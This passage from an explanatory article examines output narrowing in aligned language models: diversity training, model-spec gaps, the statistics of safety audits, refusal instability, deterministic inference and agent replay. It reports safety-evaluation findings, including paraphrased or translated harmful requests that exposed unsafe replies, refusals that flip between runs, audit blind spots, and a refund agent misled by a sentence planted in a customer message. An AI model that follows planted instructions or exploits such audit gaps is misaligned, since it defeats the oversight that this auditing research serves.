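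For each of 5,535 prompts, most of which allow many good answers, REDIPO samples 16 responses from each model. The aligned model then rewrites the base model's responses in its own style while keeping their subject. A separate AI judge removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that follow the instruction poorly. To build the training pairs for DPO, REDIPO matches only responses with similar reward scores and prefers whichever is less like the other responses to that prompt. For response i, this distinctness score is

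D(i) = 1 − (similarity to the most similar other response)

so a near-copy scores close to zero however unusual its subject. REDIPO keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in distinctness. Because the two responses in a pair have similar quality scores, the training signal mostly rewards difference.

Samuel and her or his co-authors' measure of variety was the number of distinct answers among ten samples, averaged over 100 open-ended prompts.

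 The harm figure in the table is the share of harmful requests, put directly and without tricks, that the model fulfilled.

| Model | Version | Distinct answers out of 10 | Harmful requests fulfilled | Formatting instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 8.78 | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| | Aligned | 2.56 | 4.2% | 81.7% |
| | REDIPO | 6.00 | 2.9% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 8.17 | 55.4% | 22.9% |
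| | Aligned | 5.57 | 10.4% | 82.3% |
| | REDIPO | 7.43 | 8.3% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Base | 8.79 | 52.5% | 8.9% |
| | Aligned | 5.16 | 22.5% | 74.3% |
| | REDIPO | 7.42 | 19.2% | 68.4% |

REDIPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap in variety between each aligned model and its base model. When asked to invent a monster for a game set underground, the aligned Qwen model had produced ten translucent child spirits with names like "Hollow Echo". After REDIPO, its ten monsters included a watcher made of fractured glass and a spider with a stone body. All three models fulfilled a slightly smaller share of harmful requests, but the confidence intervals overlap and each result comes from a single training run. The data therefore better support the claim that safety held steady than the claim that it improved. LLaMA became about six points worse at following formatting instructions.

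One of the comparison methods gives stronger evidence that narrowness and safety are separate. Samuel and colleagues gave the aligned LLaMA model another round of ordinary DPO, which rewarded only how well responses followed instructions. The model became narrower, dropping from 5.16 distinct answers to 3.67, and it gave the same sentence about boxing all ten times it was asked to name a combat sport. Yet the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 22.5% to 36.7%.

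A model can still become less safe if developers restore variety carelessly. DDPO, a rival method that gives more weight to unusual human-written responses, raised Qwen to 6.83 distinct answers when trained on a set of story-writing prompts, but the model then fulfilled 29.6% of harmful requests. With REDIPO, trained on the same prompts, Qwen reached 5.88 distinct answers and fulfilled 7.5% of harmful requests, far fewer than with DDPO but nominally more than the aligned model's 4.2%.

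These experiments separate variety on harmless prompts from refusals on harmful ones. They don't test the harder case of the chronic-pain question, where one reply must be strict about doses and open about treatments. The share of harmful requests fulfilled also doesn't show whether a model makes the same decision each time it receives the same request. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Samuel and colleagues warn that using REDIPO on factual tasks could encourage varied wrong answers.

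### When the rules don't settle the answer

A model's behaviour can be checked against a rule only if both the behaviour and the rule are settled. Developers guide training with long documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that combine broad principles with specific rules. Specific rules are easier to check than broad principles. For most replies, it is easy to tell whether the model has followed the rule "Refuse to give instructions for making a weapon". Many developers now prefer what Dhingra calls safe completion, in which the model withholds the dangerous details but still helps with the user's underlying need. This is often more useful than a refusal, but someone has to judge case by case whether a reply has achieved it.

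Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The model can't fully follow the instruction and also protect the company from a bad decision.

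The team collected replies from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the scenario's two values. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores across models, using the larger of the two values' results. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

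Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each reply. A reply failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios (1,000 in each sample) | All five replies pass | All five replies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
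| Strong disagreement among the five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Both columns point to gaps in the document. The rules permit several incompatible behaviours when five models give sharply different replies and all of them pass. If five different replies all fail, perhaps no reply could satisfy the rules, and Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradict one another in such cases. Some of these failures could instead come from hard requests that every model handled badly.

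The judges disagreed about 30% of the time, often because they interpreted the same passage differently. The results depend heavily on how these disagreements are counted. All five replies failed in 9.7% of the most contested scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. Even if a model gave an identical reply on every run, readers of the specification could still disagree about whether the reply complied.

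One objection to counting settled behaviour as a benefit is that the model may have settled on a default that nobody chose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where principles conflict or lack detail, the people who rank answers and the training algorithm both have a great deal of discretion. Reward training can then turn a slight preference among the rankers into a nearly fixed response. In an extreme case, told as an anecdote about OpenAI, developers accidentally trained a model too hard to produce positive text, and it steered every story toward a wedding party, whatever the opening. The developers had asked only for cheerfulness, but the scoring model apparently rated weddings as more clearly positive than other happy events.

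Less extreme defaults are harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues found that in ambiguous cases Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini models leaned towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok leaned towards efficiency. Some of these tendencies may be deliberate, but an outsider can't tell which ones from consistent behaviour alone.

Zhang and colleagues found the gaps by looking at where different models disagreed. Variation between repeated runs of one model, which they did not compare, might similarly warn developers that training has left a question open. If a model always resolved the conflict in the same way, developers would not get this warning. A defender of narrowing can reply that a stable default is easy to notice and that a developer who dislikes it can write a rule against it, but this works only if the developer happens to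 look at the right request.

### When the rule requires variety

A model that always gives its single best answer cannot comply with some requests. A user who asks for a random number from 1 to 10 wants each number to be equally likely. Any one reply, such as 7, is acceptable, so the failure can appear only in the distribution over many replies. The lopsided choices that Samanta and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning are failures of this kind. These failures are predictable, and they matter when choices need to be random, such as when selecting whom to inspect or playing a game against an opponent who can exploit a habit.

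Ordinary reward training is bad at teaching a model how often to give each answer because it scores one answer at a time. For example, if a model should choose evenly among ten numbers and each number gets the same reward, always saying 7 gets the same average reward as choosing evenly. With a KL penalty, equal rewards preserve the starting model's probabilities, including any bias toward a particular number.

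A developer could make the model choose evenly among answers by setting each answer's reward to −β·log p_ref, which cancels the starting probabilities in the formula for the optimum. For three answers that start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 0.25, the rewards would be 0.173, 0.301 and 0.402. The least likely answer needs the highest reward, and each reward must be exact. Human raters comparing individual answers have no reason to produce such scores. The reader who gave the "probably" example made the same point about scoring single answers, and guessed that learning a sensible random strategy this way might take orders of magnitude more human ratings.

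When a model can use tools, its decisions can stay predictable while the results vary. A specification can require the model to call a random-number program whenever a user asks for a random choice. The decision to call the program should then be the same on every run, and a developer can check it in a single transcript, while the program supplies the variety. No such program exists for generating ten different story ideas, so that variety has to come from the model's own distribution.

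## Auditing by sampling

An auditor can count how often a model breaks a written rule. The second claimed benefit of narrowing is that this count takes fewer runs, because one run is enough to learn what a repeatable model does with a prompt. But an audit has to cover many prompts, and narrowing does little to reduce that number.

### Two sources of error

Suppose an auditor draws M prompts at random from a large collection, runs each prompt K times, and reports the share of replies that break the rule. The reported share can miss the true rate because the auditor happened to draw unusually troublesome prompts, or because the model happened to behave unusually well or badly on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a standard result from statistics to separate these errors:

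variance of the estimated rate = V_between/M + V_within/(MK)

Each prompt has its own probability p of producing a violation. V_between is the variance of p across prompts, and V_within is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, and in about 95% of audits the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true rate. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while repeating the same prompts shrinks only the V_within term.

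If every reply either follows the rule or breaks it, V_between and V_within add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall violation rate. Training that makes the model's decisions more uniform without changing r therefore moves variance from V_within to V_between, where repeats can't reduce it.

Miller describes the same shift when an evaluator lowers the temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Doubling the runs per question cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes 0 or 1. V_within falls to 0, but V_between triples to 1/4. Lowering the temperature to zero can also change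 the average score, which would rise from 67% to 75% if the chances were initially spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score.

### What narrowing saves

Models A and B from the earlier comparison illustrate this if we count broken rules instead of wrong answers. Model A always breaks the rule on the same tenth of prompts, and Model B breaks it one time in ten on any prompt. Both have r = 0.1, so r(1 − r) = 0.09. All of this variance lies between prompts for A and within prompts for B. With 1,000 prompts and one run per prompt, the standard error for both models is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. With ten runs per prompt, B's standard error falls to √(0.09/10,000), or 0.30 points, and A's doesn't change.

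| Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Standard error, Model A | Standard error, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 points | 0.30 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 points | 0.30 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 30 points | 0.30 points |

One run of a prompt shows how Model A behaves on it, so the other nine runs add no information. But a precise estimate of A's violation rate still takes thousands of prompts, because its behaviour on one prompt doesn't predict its behaviour on the next. If an auditor knew that Model B had the same violation rate on every prompt, they could measure that rate by running a single prompt many times. Narrowing therefore reduces the number of runs needed per prompt, but not the number of prompts. If writing a good test prompt costs more than generating a reply, the narrow model can be more expensive to audit.

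Treating repeated replies to the same question as independent is a common statistical mistake, and narrowing also makes it more serious. An auditor who made this mistake with Model A's 10,000 replies would report a standard error of 0.30 points, less than a third of the true figure. Miller warns against this and against treating related questions as independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score.

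Real models fall between A and B. In an evaluation described in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. The study's planning method therefore added new items first, and new prompt wordings only when the items ran out. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a similar rule for a related estimate. If new prompts cost nothing extra and the total number of responses is fixed, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance.

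Repeated runs help more when an auditor compares two models, or two versions of one model, on the same prompts. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025) found across many benchmarks, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that the noise between runs is then typically larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's calculations, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra runs would not improve a comparison of two perfectly repeatable models.

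An auditor who runs every prompt only once can't tell whether the model's outputs are repeatable. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between new tasks and repeats when the aim is to score a fixed list. The main example has 880 programming tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score. But an auditor who has run each task only once doesn't know that the runs would agree, so a confidence interval that is valid in every case has to stay wide.

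Cheng and colleagues' solution is to run every task once, run a random 220 of them a second time, and count the disagreements. For a model whose runs agree, the narrowest interval width that can be guaranteed is proportional to 1/√(M(t + 1)), where M is the number of tasks and t is the number of repeats, compared with 1/√M without repeats. In a test on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a budget of 1,100 outputs, this design gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

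Repeatability therefore saves an auditor money when the only goal is to score a known list of tasks. The interval around that score doesn't cover tasks outside the list.

An auditor can also stop testing a prompt once its result is clear. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a method that concentrates new runs on prompts whose results are still unclear. This can delay the first test of other prompts. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had tried only 51% of the prompts after twice as many runs as there were prompts.

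### Rare outputs

A model can have a very narrow range of outputs and still produce a dangerous answer often enough to matter. Suppose it refuses a request 99.9% of the time and gives one particular harmful answer the other 0.1%. The entropy is about 0.0079 nats, so the effective number of answers is about 1.008. Over a million queries, the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers. An auditor who ran the prompt ten times would have about a 99% chance of seeing only refusals.

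A test that finds no violations sets only an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so n runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 violations per million queries. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

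Only independent runs count toward n. If an auditor runs 300 random prompts ten times each and the model never varies its reply to a given prompt, the 3,000 clean replies amount to only 300 observations. The upper limit on the share of prompts that trigger a violation is then 1%, rather than 0.1%.

Measuring probabilities directly can reveal some rare outputs before the model writes them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and other institutions calculated how likely particular queries were to produce dangerous chemical or biological information. They could compute the probability of a specific harmful text in one pass through the model. Many queries that seemed harmless in a few test runs had a small but non-zero probability of producing harmful text.

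Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to produce harmful output, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities would be. They converted each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and used the ten highest scores to fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extended the line to larger deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests that predicted the single most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

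### How often refusals flip

Safety audits often count refusals, but an aligned model may not refuse the same request every time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four aligned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He ran each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. The table shows how many did so over the five runs at each temperature.

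| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels over the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Among 112 requests related to copyright, 89.3% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

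Flip rates are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of runs, because more runs give a model more chances to change its decision. If a model departs from its usual decision on 5% of runs, an auditor has a 23% chance of seeing both decisions in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty.

Larsen also measured how often a single run matched the majority label from five runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for 98.7% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. He therefore recommends one run at a temperature of 0 and more at higher temperatures. This advice suits an auditor who wants to know a model's usual decision, but it is less suitable for finding violations, because a request that gets four refusals and one harmful reply is labeled a refusal under majority voting.

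Some apparent flips come from the judge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, but the judge assigned mixed labels to nine of them. The judge's instructions can have a larger effect. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the judge's prompt. Testing more requests or repeating each one more often would not remove this kind of error, because the same instructions affect every label.

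Rounding differences that depend on server load can also change replies at a temperature of zero, as in the Princeton study. In tests reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped from run to run, but the flips nearly cancelled out in the averages. An auditor could therefore get almost the same refusal rate twice even though the model refused a different set of requests each time.

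An auditor who changes a prompt can find violations that repeating it would miss. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran 370 harmful requests five times each on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of zero. The repeats exposed no new unsafe replies, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeats differed in wording. Putting the same requests in four other forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, exposed unsafe behaviour on 6.2% of the requests for one model and 9.2% for the other.

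Lower temperatures made refusals more repeatable in Larsen's tests, but they don't reliably make models safer. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 risky prompts 100 times each on four aligned models at a temperature of zero, and fewer times at higher temperatures. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 8% of runs at zero and about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' failure rates changed little. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at zero were incoherent text, so the result doesn't show that randomness makes models less likely to help with harmful requests. Neither Larsen nor Broadwater tested base models, so their results can't show whether alignment training made refusals more repeatable.

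### Why scoring one reply at a time misses a collapse

Most audits score each reply separately and average the results, so a reply's score doesn't depend on how often the model gives it. Reward training that scores one answer at a time has the same weakness. Suppose many users ask a travel assistant to suggest a town for a weekend trip, and ten towns would each earn 8 out of 10. A model that chooses evenly among the towns and a model that always names the same one both average 8, however many replies the auditor grades. If one town earned 9, a model that always named it would score higher than the varied one.

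*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for failures that leave every measurement in use looking normal. Bajaj's examples include a system from Pandey's study of AI agents. Its accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in variety.

To detect a collapse, an auditor has to run the same prompt at least twice and compare the replies. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks don't provide these comparisons, because they test many different items and treat each test as independent. A simple measure is the share of reply pairs that match. In the travel example, this share is 10% for the varied model and 100% for the collapsed one. The varied model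 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the same town in five straight runs, so a few repeats on a sample of prompts would catch a collapse this severe. The auditor would have to compare the towns rather than the exact text.

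## Reproducing a result, from one answer to a long task

An auditor who finds a harmful reply will usually want to reproduce it, to study it or to check that a fix has worked. The third claimed benefit of narrowing is that it makes this easier, because a model with few plausible answers will probably give the same one again. Engineers can also make an output repeat, even when the distribution is broad, by controlling how the software picks tokens and how the hardware does the arithmetic.

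### Three sources of repeatability

A narrow distribution makes a repeated answer likely but not certain. If a model gives one answer with 95% probability, two runs will both give it about 90% of the time.

A deterministic sampler removes chance from the choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, even if it is only slightly more likely than the next one. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed makes the choices repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the same seed gives the same output as long as the model, its input, the sampling settings and the arithmetic also stay the same.

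Deterministic computation means the model calculates exactly the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt. Without it, neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed guarantees the same output, because the sampler may pick a different token when the probabilities change.

A base model could repeat a whole page word for word if the seed is fixed and the computation is deterministic, even though it has a wide range of possible continuations. A model with a narrow range of outputs can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero if the computation is not deterministic.

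### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but they got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

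Many engineers blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. A GPU does many additions in parallel, and they might finish in a different order each time. But when He and colleagues multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The order of the additions stays fixed as long as the GPU receives exactly the same work. On a shared server, the work changes:

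1. The server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The GPU programs, known as kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, to keep the whole processor busy.
4. A different division adds the same numbers in a different order, so rounding changes the last digits of the token scores.
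5. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, this can change which one comes out on top.
6. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts may go separate ways from there.

Users can't see or control how busy the server is, so to them the variation looks random.

The Thinking Machines team measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an aligned model from Alibaba. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two answers don't contradict each other.

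A narrow distribution gives some protection, because rounding can't change the choice when one token has a large lead. But a long answer contains many choices, and a single near-tie is enough to separate two runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top two tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In its experiments, models ran at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the variation almost disappeared. Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility*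 (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which could affect a model's performance there too.

### What the fix costs

He and colleagues wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They needed these for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier positions into four pieces of 250 because four pieces happen to keep the processor busy. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, with 232 left over in this case, so the split doesn't depend on the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, against 26 seconds with the standard software.

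LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later adopted the kernels and cut the average slowdown to about 34%, though on a different workload. They also gave each request its own seed, so that a reply can repeat exactly at any temperature. In one of their tests, 50 trials of the same text produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. They still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is of this type.

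One user's need for an exact repeat can slow down everyone else on the server. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single deterministic request to a batch forced all the others through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and instead controls the size of the batches they receive, with padding where needed. It reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach, with the largest gains when many requests arrive at once and all need exact repeats. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the whole serving system must behave deterministically, because the scheduler and the memory cache determine what data the kernels receive. For an organisation that runs its own servers, exact repetition is now mostly a question of cost. Customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

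### Replaying an incident

A log records what a model did, but investigators often need a replay to find out why. Suppose a refund agent approves a payment that the policy forbids, and investigators suspect a misleading sentence in the customer's message. If they can reproduce the run exactly, they can delete the sentence and see whether the agent still approves the payment. Otherwise, a different result might be due to chance, so they have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates. An occasional failure might not recur at all.

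Regulated uses raise a similar problem. A bank may have to explain a decision about one customer months after its software made the decision. A saved copy of the input and output shows what the decision was, but an examiner has to run the recorded system again to check that it produces that output from that input.

An update to the model can make a result impossible to reproduce. New training changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it calculates every probability, so the old prompt and seed may lead to a different answer. Narrowing the range of outputs doesn't prevent this, since the new version may be just as narrow around another answer. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, nobody outside the company can run it. Even saved weights may not be enough. He and colleagues note that the same calculation can give different results on another GPU or software version.

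An agent's behaviour also depends on much more than the model. The table condenses Hydari and Iqbal's list of the layers where two runs can start to differ and what it takes to hold each one fixed.

| Layer | What can change | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw | The same model, input, settings and seed |
| Model and serving | The model version, batch or number format | Control of the servers, which customers of a commercial service usually lack |
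| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, list of tools | A saved copy of everything the model received |
| Surrounding program | Retries, timeouts, checks on the output | The same program version, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | Databases, web pages, the clock | Recorded tool results or a snapshot |

Exact repetition can also help outsiders notice that a model has changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version. This comparison works only if an unchanged model would have given the same output.

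Replaying a run doesn't show how often its result would occur. An investigator who reuses the seed of a failed run will see the failure every time, even if it occurs only once in a thousand runs, so estimating the failure rate requires new seeds. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general because it suppresses variety, though the paper accepts that the unplanned variation caused by rounding is "not purely cosmetic". A developer can keep the variety and still be able to replay each run by deliberately varying the seed and saving it each time.

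### Small differences over many steps

Agents take many steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them. If each step repeats with probability 0.99, a run of n steps repeats in full with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for ten steps, 49% for 70 steps and less than 1% for 500. For a 70-step run to repeat 99% of the time, each step would have to repeat with probability of about 0.99986.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every difference as permanent. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, a program turns the text into an action, a tool returns a result, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. If the model words its reasoning differently in two runs but requests the same customer record, it receives the same result and may continue in the same way. If it requests the record in one run and asks the customer a question in the other,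 the next prompts will differ, and so may everything after that.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because the chance of repeating a step depends on what the tools return. In a test with a single round of feedback, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partly completed plan, and then a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher after a message that invalidated part of the plan than after one that reported normal progress. Random noise had a similar effect. The increase was smaller in heavily aligned models, so narrowing did make them less sensitive to unexpected feedback.

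Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how closely repeated runs of complete agents match. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a free calendar slot or emailing a contact. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

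Yagubyan compared every pair of runs in two ways. To score the tools and their order, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. To score the arguments, which are the details the agent passes to a tool, he divided the number of matching details by the number of distinct details across the two calls. Agreement averaged 0.87 on tools and their order but 0.69 on arguments. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

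Unclear instructions made the agents less consistent. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for the other tasks. The differences between models on this measure were not statistically significant. A developer who wants repeatable actions may therefore gain more from writing a clearer request than from switching models.

Where agreement on tools was at least 0.90, the agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Agreement on arguments didn't predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. This result is partly due to his scoring rules, which required certain tools and checked only some of the arguments. In his tasks, searches for "Alice" and "alice" led to the same contact. In a payment system, the arguments include the amount and the recipient, so a run that changed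 either could use the right tools in the right order and still do serious harm.

Yagubyan also found that when repeated runs diverged, 60% first did so in the first two steps, and he recommends that developers monitor those steps. But even the tasks he classed as hard took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The study therefore can't show where a 70-step run would diverge. It also included no base models. Yagubyan suggests that training on tool use teaches the choice of tool more reliably than the details, but he didn't test this.

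### How the errors divide on longer tasks

Differences between runs matter most when they change whether the result is right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error comes from variance and how much from bias. The study came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. Its main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error:

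variance share = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

Under the right-or-wrong scoring used earlier, the variance share is 0 for Model A, whose failures are fixed, and 90% for Model B, whose failures are random.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all released in the first half of 2025. They also trained small models for an artificial task.

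| Task | What the model does | How the team measured error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge | Distance between the model's answer probabilities and the correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software over many actions | Share of unit tests that the code fails |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about safety, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals | Departure from the desired answer |
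| Artificial optimisation | Imitates a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface | Distance from the lowest point |

For the language-model tasks, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. The variance on those two tests therefore reflects both a lack of repeatability and a lack of invariance to the choice of examples. The safety questions also had an open-ended version with no fixed correct answer, for which the team measured only how much the replies differed in meaning.

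On every task, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The simplest explanation is that models think longer about hard questions and guess more on them. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by average reasoning length, does not establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping also sorts questions by difficulty.

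They therefore made a second comparison, dividing the runs of each GPQA and SWE-bench question at the median length. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, even though accuracy was similar in both halves. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, but long reasoning may still be a symptom of inconsistency and not its cause, because a run may become long when the model takes an unusual path. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

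Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. As size increased, variance accounted for a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The variance in that task had a different source, because the models always chose their most likely token and only the starting point changed.

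Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. As expected, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Like voting, averaging rarely suits an agent's actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

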